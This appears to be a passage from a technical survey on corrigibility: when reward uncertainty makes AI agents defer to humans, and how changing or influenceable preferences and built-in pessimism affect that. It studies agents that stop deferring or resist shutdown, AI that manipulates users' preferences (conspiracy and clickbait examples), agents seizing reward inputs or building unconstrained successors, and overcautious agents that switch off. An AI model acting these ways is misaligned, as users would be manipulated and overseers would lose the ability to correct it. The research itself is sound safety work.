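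Cao and colleagues need only two environments, or one environment and two discount rates, to identify the reward. Observing behaviour in two versions of the 12-room building gives 48 equations for 24 unknowns, the values of the 12 rooms in each version. If the two versions differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant.

The conditions are demanding because the person must have the same reward function in both cases, and the learner must know her behaviour and noise level exactly. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring her behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. A designer cannot set someone's discount rate, but the learner could watch a patient person and an impatient one if both have the same reward function. One environment is enough if the task has a fixed length, the learner already knows the reward at the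 end, and some further conditions hold.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward is still unidentifiable in the original assistance game, because the human and the robot share a single environment. The paper suggests combining the game with several tasks.

Seeing more environments may not help a learner that is also unsure how people choose. A contrary owner orders the drink she likes less in every café, so the household robot can't distinguish her from an owner who orders the drink she prefers, and its confidence stays at 95% wherever it follows her.

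### When the remaining doubt matters

Unidentifiability is harmless if the same act is best under every reward function that fits the feedback. At the original café, the soup of the day is worth 2.5 on average under both of the robot's reward functions, so the robot can order it without knowing which soup she likes. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback determine the reward well enough for the learner to find the best behaviour in the environment where it collected the feedback. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they do not show how to weigh gambles.

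Now suppose the café opens a branch that serves only mushroom soup. The soup there is worth either 10 or −5, and toast is still worth 1, so the better lunch depends on which reward function is correct.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. A person's behaviour reveals only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If a new environment changes the probabilities of those outcomes, reward functions that fit all the old data can give the action any value there. The theorem requires that reward can depend on how an action turns out, so it would not apply if designers could safely assume that only the situation and the action matter.

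### What lasting doubt does to a choice

Suppose the robot now brings the regular her lunch from the new branch. It cannot contact her beforehand and never sees whether she eats it. The soup is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, and toast is worth 1. Like the robot with the letters, this one maximises expected reward, so it brings soup every day. It never learns which reward function is true, so the chance that she hates the soup stays at 50%.

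A robot that can ask her brings soup if she likes mushrooms and toast if she doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is 3 more than without asking. Letting her veto the soup in favour of toast gives the same expected reward.

Lasting doubt gives an agent a reason to defer only if it affects the agent's choice and the agent thinks people can still resolve it. If mushroom soup were worth either 10 or 2, it would beat toast in both cases, so asking her would gain nothing. If the robot thinks she can answer only with probability q, asking gains 3q on average. With a penalty of 0.5 for interrupting her, the robot asks only if q is above one sixth.

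Her answer also has to be reliable. If she is right with probability p, following her answer is worth 7.5p − 2. That is better than bringing the soup without asking only if p is above 0.6.

Doubt about how she chooses therefore gives the robot less reason to defer to her. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she is contrary when she answers, and assumes that otherwise she answers correctly. It then expects her to be right 95% of the time, so following her answer is worth about 5.1 instead of 5.5. If it thought the chance was 50%, her answer would give it no information and following it would be worth 1.75, so the robot would bring the soup without asking. Watching her longer could not change this, because her behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

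For an agent to defer to people, they also have to be its source for what it doesn't know. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. If the robot can find out about the mushrooms without her, it has no need to give her a veto. An agent that expects to learn later without human help can therefore stop deferring now.

Under these conditions, an agent's doubt about the reward can rarely be both permanent and useful. Once the regular says that she hates mushrooms, the robot has no further reason to ask about them. Asking would have been pointless from the start if nothing she could say or do, including a veto, would settle the question. Doubt gives an agent a reason to keep deferring only as long as new situations raise questions that its earlier feedback left open and that people can answer.

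### Hiding the goal from the agent

Designers might try to give the agent a doubt that people can resolve but it never can, so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown in order to learn. The robot in the field did not know whether the family wanted a pitch or an orchard. It let them switch it off because it expected their own work to be worth 0.6 and its compromise only 0.4. As Arbital points out, the robot can expect the family to do better only if what they do depends on what they want, and then it can learn what they want by watching them.

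Suppose the designers instead make the robot believe that the family would do the same thing either way, such as laying a lawn with a few fruit trees. The robot would then learn nothing by watching them. But shutdown would still be worth 0.6 only if this lawn were worth 0.6 on average across the two possibilities. The robot is a better gardener than the family and could lay the same lawn itself, so its best compromise would be worth at least 0.6 and it would have no reason to hand over the field.

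The designers could also make the true goal unrelated to anything people do. The robot would then gain nothing by letting the family decide, and would again act on the average.

Arbital's argument leaves one narrow gap, because people might reveal what they know only after the agent is off. Suppose the family keeps its plan in a sealed envelope until the robot has shut down. The robot then has a reason to shut down, but only if it believes that it cannot open the envelope itself, question the children, or guess the plan from what the family has bought. A more capable robot is less likely to believe that.

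### Agents that do not average

The robot brought soup because it averaged over the two reward functions. A robot that plans for the worst case compares the worst-case rewards, −5 for soup and 1 for toast, so it brings toast even when there is nobody to ask. It will keep doing so for as long as it considers both reward functions possible, so its caution never fades if feedback can't rule either one out.

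But it does not produce deference. If the robot asks, the worst case is that she hates mushrooms and gets toast, which is worth 1. Bringing toast without asking is also worth 1, so even a tiny penalty for interrupting her stops the robot from asking, and she never gets mushroom soup even if she loves it.

Planning for the worst case also requires designers to rule out some reward functions in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a robot that treats every reward function as possible. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any behaviour under any reward function.

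An agent with incomplete preferences might leave soup and toast unranked because its two reward functions rank them differently. It could then ask the regular, but the missing ranking doesn't require it to. Spizzirri argues that such an agent still has to act. It can weigh the reward functions against each other, pick arbitrarily, or leave every such decision to a person, though Spizzirri thinks this last option does not scale.

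People's own preferences can be incomplete too. Someone with two job offers may be unable to rank one above the other or call them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if she must choose between such options anyway, she looks irrational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything, because she may choose differently each time. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, even about things she can compare. They conclude that the robot's model must allow for options she cannot compare. The robot would then not mistake her changes of mind for errors, but she still could not answer if it asked which job she prefers.

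## Preferences that keep changing

An agent cannot learn from old feedback what a person wants in a new situation or after a change of mind. If the kitchen robot's owner no longer likes curry, 10,000 evenings of ratings show only what she used to like. An agent that allows for such changes never finishes learning, so its caution could last.

### A belief that stops narrowing

Take the robot that received noisy readings of U, an action's value to the human. Suppose U now drifts: between readings it moves by a random amount with mean 0 and variance q. A reading with noise variance r cuts the variance of the robot's belief from P to Pr/(P + r), and the next move adds q. The variance settles at the level where each reading removes exactly as much as each move adds:

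P²/(P + r) = q

Solving for P gives the steady variance just before a reading:

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

This way of updating is called a Kalman filter. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) gives the same equations for choosing among options whose payoffs change. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) uses a Kalman filter to learn a person's reward weights from her corrections to a robot's movements.

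In the earlier example, readings had a noise variance of 4 and the human was noisily rational with β = 0.25. Under the break-even rule, the robot defers to her if the variance of its belief is more than half the magnitude of the action's expected value.

| Drift per step (q) | Steady variance | Standard deviation | Defers if the expected value is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never, unless it is exactly 0 |
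| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.45 | −0.41 and 0.41 |
| 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.83 | −1.37 and 1.37 |

For an action with an expected value of 1, the robot keeps deferring only if q is above 0.056. Drift at that rate is fast, because after 18 steps it alone would have a variance of 1, as much as the robot's initial uncertainty. With slower drift, the robot still defers on close decisions, which a robot that assumes fixed preferences eventually makes itself.

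If the human is rational, the agent's incentive to defer levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. For an action worth 1 on average, the incentive settles at about 0.002 if q is 0.01 and 0.046 if q is 0.1. A penalty of 0.01 for interrupting her would therefore end deference when q is 0.01 but not when q is 0.1.

### How often to ask

So far the robot has received a reading at every step, whether or not it defers. Suppose instead that it gets one only when it defers to the noisy human, and that the expected value stays at 1. The variance then grows by q with each step the robot takes alone. Even if the drift is slow, the variance eventually passes 0.5 and the robot defers again, which gives it a reading that lowers the variance to about 0.44. The robot defers about every sixth step at q = 0.01 and about every 56th at q = 0.001. A robot that also counted the reading's value for later decisions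 would defer a little sooner.

The source of the uncertainty matters too. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studied an agent choosing among options with drifting rewards, which it observes with noise. At a given level of uncertainty, the value of exploring an option never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. For the robot, a steady variance of 0.5 could come from drift of 0.056 and noise of 4, or from drift of 0.01 and noise of 25. One more reading reduces the variance by 0.056 in the first case but only 0.01 in the second.

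Agents that ignore this difference can do worse than agents that never explore. In one of Piray's simulations, four options differed greatly in noise but had the same drift. Two standard methods that explore more when they are more uncertain lost about 100 and 105 points of reward relative to the best choices. An agent that always took the option with the highest estimate lost 85.

### Sudden changes

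People also change their minds abruptly. Suppose the household robot thinks there is a 1% chance each night that its owner's preference between coffee and tea flips. As before, she orders the drink she prefers four mornings in five. However many coffees she orders in a row, the robot is never more than 98.7% sure before her next order that she still prefers coffee, and three tea orders in a row then make it favour tea. A robot that rules out change and has seen 80 orders for coffee and 20 for tea would favour tea only after seeing 61 more orders for tea than for coffee from then on. But a coffee lover orders tea three times in a row about once every 155 mornings, and the robot that allows for change then wrongly favours tea.

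The robot has reason to ask at regular intervals if its owner's preferences drift gradually, and to ask after a surprise, such as a second order for tea, if they might change suddenly. But it needs feedback to be surprised. If the owner stopped placing orders and the robot went on making coffee, its confidence would fall to about 68% after 50 mornings, so it would eventually have reason to ask even without a surprise.

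A robot with the wrong model of change can still do fairly well. According to the 2015 survey, the Kalman filter performs very well with both drift and sudden changes, although a method designed for sudden changes beats it when the changes are clear-cut.

Designers can also discount old data without modelling change. *ODIN* (2025), which describes a system for turning questions into database queries, lists two common methods: keeping only a window of recent feedback, and gradually reducing the weight of older feedback. The second method gives the same estimates as the drift model once that model reaches its steady state. Each reading loses about 5% of its weight per step at q = 0.01 and about 15% at q = 0.1.

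With a window, the robot would have to remember fewer than four readings to keep deferring to the noisy human about an action worth 1, so this kind of caution wastes a lot of evidence. A window that holds a fixed number of readings also has no effect if feedback stops, because the old readings never leave it. A window that covers a fixed period avoids this problem.

### Assistants with out-of-date notes

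Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested how agents built from language models handle sudden changes in users' preferences. The agents kept written notes about each user's preferences, and other language models simulated most of the users' behaviour. In one set of tasks, the agents fetched and placed household objects. After the agents had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed those preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them on new tasks.

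| Agent | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Receives corrections after mistakes | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agent that could only ask before acting did worse than an agent with no memory after preferences changed. Once it had noted a preference with confidence, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking. In a shopping task, however, it beat the agent with no memory by 56% to 27%, but did worse than the agents that received corrections.

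The trained system asked less as feedback accumulated because it had a relevant note, not because it had computed a narrow posterior. Liang and colleagues also proved that when preferences can switch, an agent's expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks if it sees nothing ambiguous and never receives corrections. With corrections, it needs to make only one mistake per switch. The proof does not cover an agent that trusts its notes less as they age, because tasks would become ambiguous to it again.

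In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) first asked people how an assistant should respond to preferences of different reliability. When a preference was clear and nothing contradicted it, 90% of choices went to the reply that simply acted on it. When later remarks had put the preference in doubt, only 8.5% went to that kind of reply, and 82% went to one that asked a question, checked the old preference or offered several options.

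Eight language models did not adapt nearly as well in simulated conversations. Their replies used an acceptable strategy 83% of the time for clear preferences but only 37% for doubtful ones. When choosing among four replies, they picked an acceptable one for doubtful preferences 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also carry out the right strategy when told which one to use. So the models could recognise when caution was appropriate, but usually acted on the old preference. Prompting did not fix this, but training on people's choices helped somewhat.

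### Where the drift model falls short

The caution depends on the assumed value of q, which an agent can also learn. Suppose the person's preferences never change, and the robot starts out treating a drift of 0.1 and no drift as equally likely. After 100 readings, the odds in favour of no drift are typically about 13 to 1, and after 200 they are about 500 to 1. The robot's caution then fades as before, but later. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) estimated drift separately for each user of a recommender system and found no drift for some users.

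Designers could fix q at a high value, but the robot would then waste evidence. If it assumes drift of 0.1 and U never changes, the average squared error of its estimate stays at 0.32 however many readings it gets. A robot that correctly assumed no drift would have an error of 0.04 after 100 readings.

Assuming too little drift is also dangerous, because changes in preferences then look like mistakes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that standard preference training for language models assumes a fixed reward, so changes in people's preferences appear as noise in the labels. A robot that mistakes change for noise will overestimate β, the noise in the human's choices. It will then stop deferring at a higher variance, which makes it less willing to defer just as its belief goes out of date.

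Allowing for drift also doesn't make the agent uncertain about features that its model lacks. The sandwich robot could expect the weights on price and taste to change every day and still bring satay to someone with a nut allergy. New features can also appear when one concept splits into two. In Spizzirri's example, an assistant learns to get people's consent, meaning their explicit approval. Later it becomes close enough to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Users can now give explicit approval without being free from manipulation, and a changing weight on "consent" cannot represent that difference.

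Asking may not reveal a missing preference either. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for assistants, includes preferences that people form only when the assistant shows them relevant information. A direct question cannot reveal these, because the person has no answer yet.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone's choices can also change while her preferences stay the same, because she is still discovering them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person trying out ways to arrange her desk. In the paper's model, she suggests one of several options in each round, and the robot carries out that option or another one. She then experiences the reward, but the robot never sees it, so it can learn what she likes only from her later suggestions.

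A robot that assumes a person already knows her preferences becomes overconfident while she is still learning them. Chan and colleagues simulated five ways a person might learn about four options. For three of the five ways of learning, the robot's estimate of the true rewards was worse after five choices than its prior.

The robot can also trap her in a bad habit. Suppose she always suggests whatever has seemed best so far, and the robot always carries out her most frequent suggestion. If the better option gives poor results early on, she may start suggesting the other one. Once the robot's choice matches her suggestion, she may never try the better option again. The robot can prevent this by making her try every option occasionally, but less and less often over time. Chan and colleagues proved that the share of bad choices then falls to zero, provided she suggests the option with the best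 results so far more often than any other.

In a version where the robot either acts or lets her choose, a trained robot went through three stages. It first tried the options at random so that she could learn about them, then let her choose while it watched, and finally acted on what it had learned. It deferred little at the start, when she knew too little for her choices to be informative. Because she had to learn first, the robot began deferring later, but it still eventually stopped.

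How well the robot can help depends on how much it can learn from her suggestions. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure does badly alone. With help, her average loss over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help, because the robot could infer from each suggestion whether the previous option had worked. But the robot has to model her learning reasonably well. When it assumed that she already knew her preferences, the results were worse than with no help for four of the five kinds of learner. All these learners were simple simulations, so it is unclear how real people would fare.

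### When the agent can change what people want

In the models of change so far, the robot's actions don't affect what people prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions make up a cognitive state that determines how she evaluates events. The AI's actions can change this state as well as the world around her. The designers therefore have to decide which of her possible states to use when evaluating events.

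In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100. If the AI uses Bob's current rating at each step, the total for showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step on. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one.

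Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Objective | Preferences that count | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Influencing her even more freely, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Keeping her as she is, or satisfying old wishes she now regrets |
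| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Influence that those preferences favour, as in Derek's case |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Doing little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step ahead | Quick gains with hidden long-term harm, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Whatever the designers chose, which can still push her away from those preferences |
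| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have; none may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Often doing nothing |

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first objective, and that standard RLHF for language models comes closest to the second. These matches are approximate. The small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

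Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem. Planning further ahead gives the AI more ways to influence a person and more time to gain reward from doing so. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of cases that an AI that maximises a person's real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change her preferences if doing so would raise the long-run average of that reward. Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive, but the AI then also fails to account for delayed harm. In their clickbait example, the user's trust falls only after the AI has earned its reward.

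The choice of objective also determines whether changing preferences keep an agent cautious. If only a person's initial preferences count, later changes don't matter, and the agent's uncertainty about the initial ones can shrink permanently. If her current preferences count, the agent still has reason to ask about them, but it can also gain by changing them. For example, a kitchen robot penalized for interrupting its owner could ask fewer questions by serving the same few dishes until she wants nothing else. If the objective is to satisfy the preferences she would have had without the agent, her answers become less informative the more it has influenced her.

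A veto may not protect a person whose preferences can change, because the agent may be able to influence her before she uses it. Bob, for example, would refuse the conspiracy theories at first but approve of them afterwards. More certainty about his preferences would not help, since Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows all his possible reward functions and how its actions change them.

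The problem is much easier when preferences don't respond to earlier actions, as results for assistance games show. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preferences change in every round. Their learning algorithms work for any sequence of preferences fixed before the game begins. If an adversary can instead choose each preference in response to earlier play, the human and the assistant can lose a fixed share of the reward in every round, however long they learn. With three possible preferences and two signals, they lose on average at least a sixth of a point per round, out of a maximum of one. This is a worst case, because real people's preferences don't change in the most damaging way possible.

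Asking a question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A robot that asks often to keep up with someone's changing tastes may therefore cause some of the changes.

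## Keeping an agent uncertain on purpose

An agent that allows for changing preferences can still learn that someone's preferences are stable, and its caution then fades as before. Designers could instead build in uncertainty that feedback does not remove. They could do this by changing the agent's beliefs, how it learns from evidence, or how it turns beliefs into decisions.

The robot that received noisy readings of an action's value can illustrate all of these. Its belief about that value started with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and its readings averaged 1 with a noise variance of 4. The human was noisily rational with β = 0.25. The robot deferred to her as long as the variance of its belief was above 0.5, so it stopped deferring after four readings.

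### Altering the beliefs

A designer can tell the robot that its readings are noisier than they are. If the robot assumes a noise variance of 64, the variance of its estimate after n readings is 64/(64 + n). This reaches 0.5 at the 64th reading, so the robot still stops deferring, but only after sixteen times as many readings as it otherwise would.

A floor on the variance prevents the robot's caution from fading as it becomes sure of the reward. The robot computes its posterior as usual, but treats the variance as at least 0.6 when it decides whether to defer. It then always defers on any action whose expected value is between −1.2 and 1.2. Assuming that preferences drift has a similar effect.

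The designer can also reserve some probability for rewards the robot has not thought of. Suppose the robot always assigns a 2% chance to its readings measuring something other than what the human wants. If they do, its belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the action may be terrible, and the human's veto is worth about 4 on average. If the readings are sound, deferring after 60 of them loses 0.02. Deferring therefore gains 0.98 × (−0.02) + 0.02 × 4 = 0.06, as much as it did before the first reading. Any reserve above about 0.5% is enough to make the robot defer.

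More readings leave the 2% doubt unchanged only if those readings are equally likely whether or not they measure the right thing. Her veto also has to reflect what the readings miss. If she keeps approving the same action, even this doubt should fade, unless the designer makes the robot ignore her approvals.

### Altering the updating rule

Tempered Bayesian updating raises the likelihood (the chance of the new evidence under each hypothesis) to a power η, the learning rate. At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the belief never changes. At η = 0.4, each reading counts as 0.4 of a reading, so the robot stops deferring after ten readings instead of four.

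Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use tempering to improve learning when the model is wrong. In one experiment, about half of the 100 data points lay exactly at the origin and the rest were scattered around a flat line. The learner wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. With ordinary updating, it fitted needlessly complicated curves and predicted badly. Their SafeBayes method, which uses the data to choose the learning rate, chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

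SafeBayes would probably not help the kitchen robot whose odds reached 540,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. It sets the rate η far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior has failed to concentrate, and the robot's had concentrated. A designer could set η to 0.4 by hand, which would reduce the odds after 100 evenings to about 200 to 1, but they would still reach 540,000 to 1 after 250 evenings.

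Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, limit the total weight of the evidence. Their learner assumes that its data are close to what the model would produce, but not exactly right. In a common version, n observations count as roughly

1 / (1/n + 1/α)

observations, which is never more than α. In their coin-tossing example, they allow for corruption that shifts the share of heads by about two percentage points, which makes α 1,250. If the coin then lands heads 51% of the time, an ordinary learner eventually rejects the hypothesis that it is fair. The coarsened learner continues to think it is probably fair, however many tosses it sees. At 56% heads, it rejects the hypothesis too. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage is that the belief can stay wider than necessary, for example if the model is better than the designer feared.

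With α = 4, the robot's variance would stay above 0.5 forever. But the reasoning that gave 1,250 for the coin would justify α = 4 only if the designer expected the readings to be off by about 1.4, which is more than the action seems to be worth. The cap also distorts the robot's estimate. Even after unlimited readings, the prior keeps half the weight, so if the readings averaged −1, the robot would estimate the value at 0 permanently. A variance floor avoids this problem because it changes only the decision to defer.

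### Altering the decision rule

A robot can also keep an accurate belief and act on it pessimistically. Suppose it plans for the worst value within the central 95% of its belief, a range that initially runs from −0.96 to 2.96. In the worst case, acting loses 0.96. Deferring loses 0.07, because the human might let a slightly bad action through. Switching itself off loses nothing, so the robot does that. From the twelfth reading on, the whole range is positive and the robot acts, so it never defers. Pessimistic language-model rewards have a similar limitation.

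With incomplete preferences, the robot ranks one option above another only if that option is better for every value in that range. Until the twelfth reading, it ranks none of acting, deferring and switching off above another. The robot may defer, but only an extra rule, such as "ask when undecided", would make it do so.

| Change to the robot | When it stops deferring |
|---|---|
| None | After 4 readings |
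| Assumes 16 times the real noise | After 64 readings |
| Variance floor of 0.6 | Never |
| 2% reserved for unknown rewards | Never |
| Learning rate of 0.4 | After 10 readings |
| Evidence capped at 4 readings | Never |
| Plans for the worst of the central 95% | It never defers |
| Ranks options only where the central 95% agrees | After 12 readings, if told to ask when undecided |

Policy mixing bypasses the belief altogether by making the robot obey at random on a fixed schedule.

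### What the extra uncertainty costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what a designer gives up by making a robot more uncertain. In their model, the designer programs a robot for an unknown customer, knowing how much an action's value varies among customers. The robot receives a noisy observation of this customer's value. The designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by telling it that the observation is noisier than it really is. The customer gets the most value when the variance of the robot's belief equals that of the true posterior, and less if the designer increases the variance further.

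When there is only one action to consider, letting a noisily rational human veto it loses little, because she seldom refuses anything valuable. At β = 0.25, the average loss is at most 0.07, not counting the interruption.

The loss grows when the robot has to choose what to propose. Suppose customers value the Grand hotel at 1 on average and the Park at 0, with a variance of 1 for each. Rob's observations of Alice have a noise variance of 1 and suggest values of 1 for the Grand and 3 for the Park. With the correct noise level, Rob estimates 1 for the Grand and 1.5 for the Park, and proposes the Park. If the designer tells Rob the noise variance is 4, Rob's estimate for the Park drops to 0.6 and Rob proposes the Grand. Alice can veto the Grand, but Rob never mentions the Park, which would have been worth 0.5 more to her on average.

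Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated that the same incentive to defer reduced the value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. They infer that oversight is likely to become harder to build in as an AI's decisions become more complex. A variance floor would avoid Rob's mistake because it leaves the estimates unchanged.

These results assume bell-curve beliefs and a noisily rational customer, and Wängberg and colleagues consider such assumptions typically unrealistic. Designers also cannot check what the true posterior is. If the prior leaves out something the customer wants, the robot's posterior may be too narrow, and some extra variance could make the robot more useful.

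### Asking a mentor about the unfamiliar

A variance floor can keep a robot equally unsure about familiar and new tasks, so that it asks about its thousandth cup of coffee as readily as its first dose of medicine. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent whose caution depends on how new a situation is to it. The agent receives a reward signal instead of inferring someone's preferences, but it is unsure what will be rewarded. It considers a very large set of world-models that each predict future observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It selects the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

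A mentor, who may be a person, can choose an action on the agent's behalf. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor when the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks when its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible reward. The robot in the previous example had no such rule, so its pessimism led it to switch itself off.

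Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. They also proved that, for a broad class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause one, even if the designers cannot describe the event or recognise it when it happens.

The proof uses a doubt that ordinary experience cannot remove. Suppose a kitchen robot has never cooked wild mushrooms. One of its world-models is true, and another makes the same predictions until someone cooks wild mushrooms, after which it predicts that every reward will be zero. Evenings without mushrooms fit both models equally well, so they never change the ratio of the models' probabilities. If the robot's worst-case set includes the second model, cooking mushrooms has a worst-case value of zero. The robot therefore cooks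 something else or, if every option looks that bad, asks the mentor.

To include such models, the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. According to the theorem, the probability that it causes the event first is at most

(1 − s) / (c × w)

where s is the share of belief the set covers, w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the mushroom model relative to the true one. If w is 1/2 and c is 1/1,000, a share of 95% gives a limit of 100, which guarantees nothing. A share of 99.9999% gives a limit of 0.2%. Cohen and Hutter note that designers could in effect raise w by letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first.

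The agent can do better than its mentor instead of just imitating it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism would help an agent that is unsure what its reward measures. The reward might be whatever number someone types into a computer, or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would expect little reward from seizing it, because doing so would earn little if the reward measures satisfaction. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

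The agent is impractical except with very simple sets of world-models. The performance results also don't show how long the agent takes to match its mentor or to stop asking.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar guarantees from a simpler agent. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose, so it is cautious even though it maximises ordinary expected reward.

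At each step, the agent predicts its average future reward, giving less weight to later rewards. If this prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Because no reward is higher than 1, a probability of 2/(L + 1) that every future reward will be −L is always enough to bring in the mentor. With L = 999, that is a 1 in 500 chance.

Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. These takeovers slowly get longer as t grows. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of its best mentor. They proved that regret over the first T steps is at most of order T^(2/3+ε), for any positive ε. The share of steps at which the agent is noticeably behind its best mentor therefore shrinks toward zero. Ignoring ε and constant factors, the bound is 1% of the number of steps after one million steps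 and 0.1% after one billion.

Those constant factors are large, because some of them grow with the square of L. The lessons also take up much of the mentors' time. With a discount rate of 0.99, the schedule in the proof puts a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and still about 4% around the trillionth.

In familiar conditions, handovers for safety become rare. Every ordinary reward is evidence against the models that predicted a disaster by now, so the agent becomes more confident about the near future and its predicted value stays high. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of these handovers, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

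L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount rate and w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million.

The agent defers again when something new happens because its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Some of these programs model a world where rewards are normal until a certain condition is met, and every reward after that is −L. Past rewards are no evidence against these models, because the condition has never been met. Once it is met, they predict −L immediately, so the agent's predicted value drops. The drop is larger if a short program can identify the moment, because shorter programs get more prior probability. A fairly short program can identify "the first dish with wild mushrooms", but identifying an ordinary evening by its date alone takes a longer one. Few conditions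 have very short programs, so the agent eventually runs out of novelties simple enough to trigger a handover.

The agent's own reward-maximising policy also avoids causing such events. Suppose K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, this policy never triggers the event before a mentor does, and so never triggers it at all if no mentor does. A larger L extends the protection to later occurrences. If L is 1,024 times this minimum, for example, the policy cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences.

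Each extra bit doubles the L required. An event that takes 100 bits to recognise, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, needs an L above 10^30 before counting C. The limit on handovers for safety would then also be above 10^30. The actual number of handovers could be far lower, but the theorem does not show that an agent can be both protected against complicated events and independent within a useful time.

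Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that no computer can run their agent exactly. They hope that neural networks could approximate it, and they cite the work on pessimistic reward models as evidence that designers can train pessimism into a network, but they have not tested the agent experimentally.

The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. It would be as reluctant to cure a disease for the first time as to cause one, if both were equally simple to recognise. If the mentors could not cure the disease themselves, the agent might never cure it either.

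The guarantee is useful only if the mentors are safe. A mentor needs to know at least one safe action at each handover, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. This can be hard when the mentor takes over halfway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Preferences with gaps and priorities

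Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe assistants need incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty, because a robot that ranks every option on a single scale will treat a person's wavering between incomparable options as error. For example, suppose Alice cares about both comfort and price. She may waver between the Grand, which scores 9 for comfort and 3 for price, and the Park, which scores 5 for comfort and 8 for price.

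If Rob keeps separate scores, it ranks one hotel above another only when that hotel is better overall on both. Benavoli and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than Rob's other options. If Alice makes mistakes and Rob is certain of her scores, deferring is still the worse option when one hotel beats the other on both. But when one hotel is more comfortable and the other is cheaper, Rob remains undecided. More feedback would make the scores more precise but wouldn't show Rob how to weigh comfort against price, so Rob can stay undecided even after it is certain of the scores. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an undecided robot takes no action, so the designer would have to add a rule that makes it ask.

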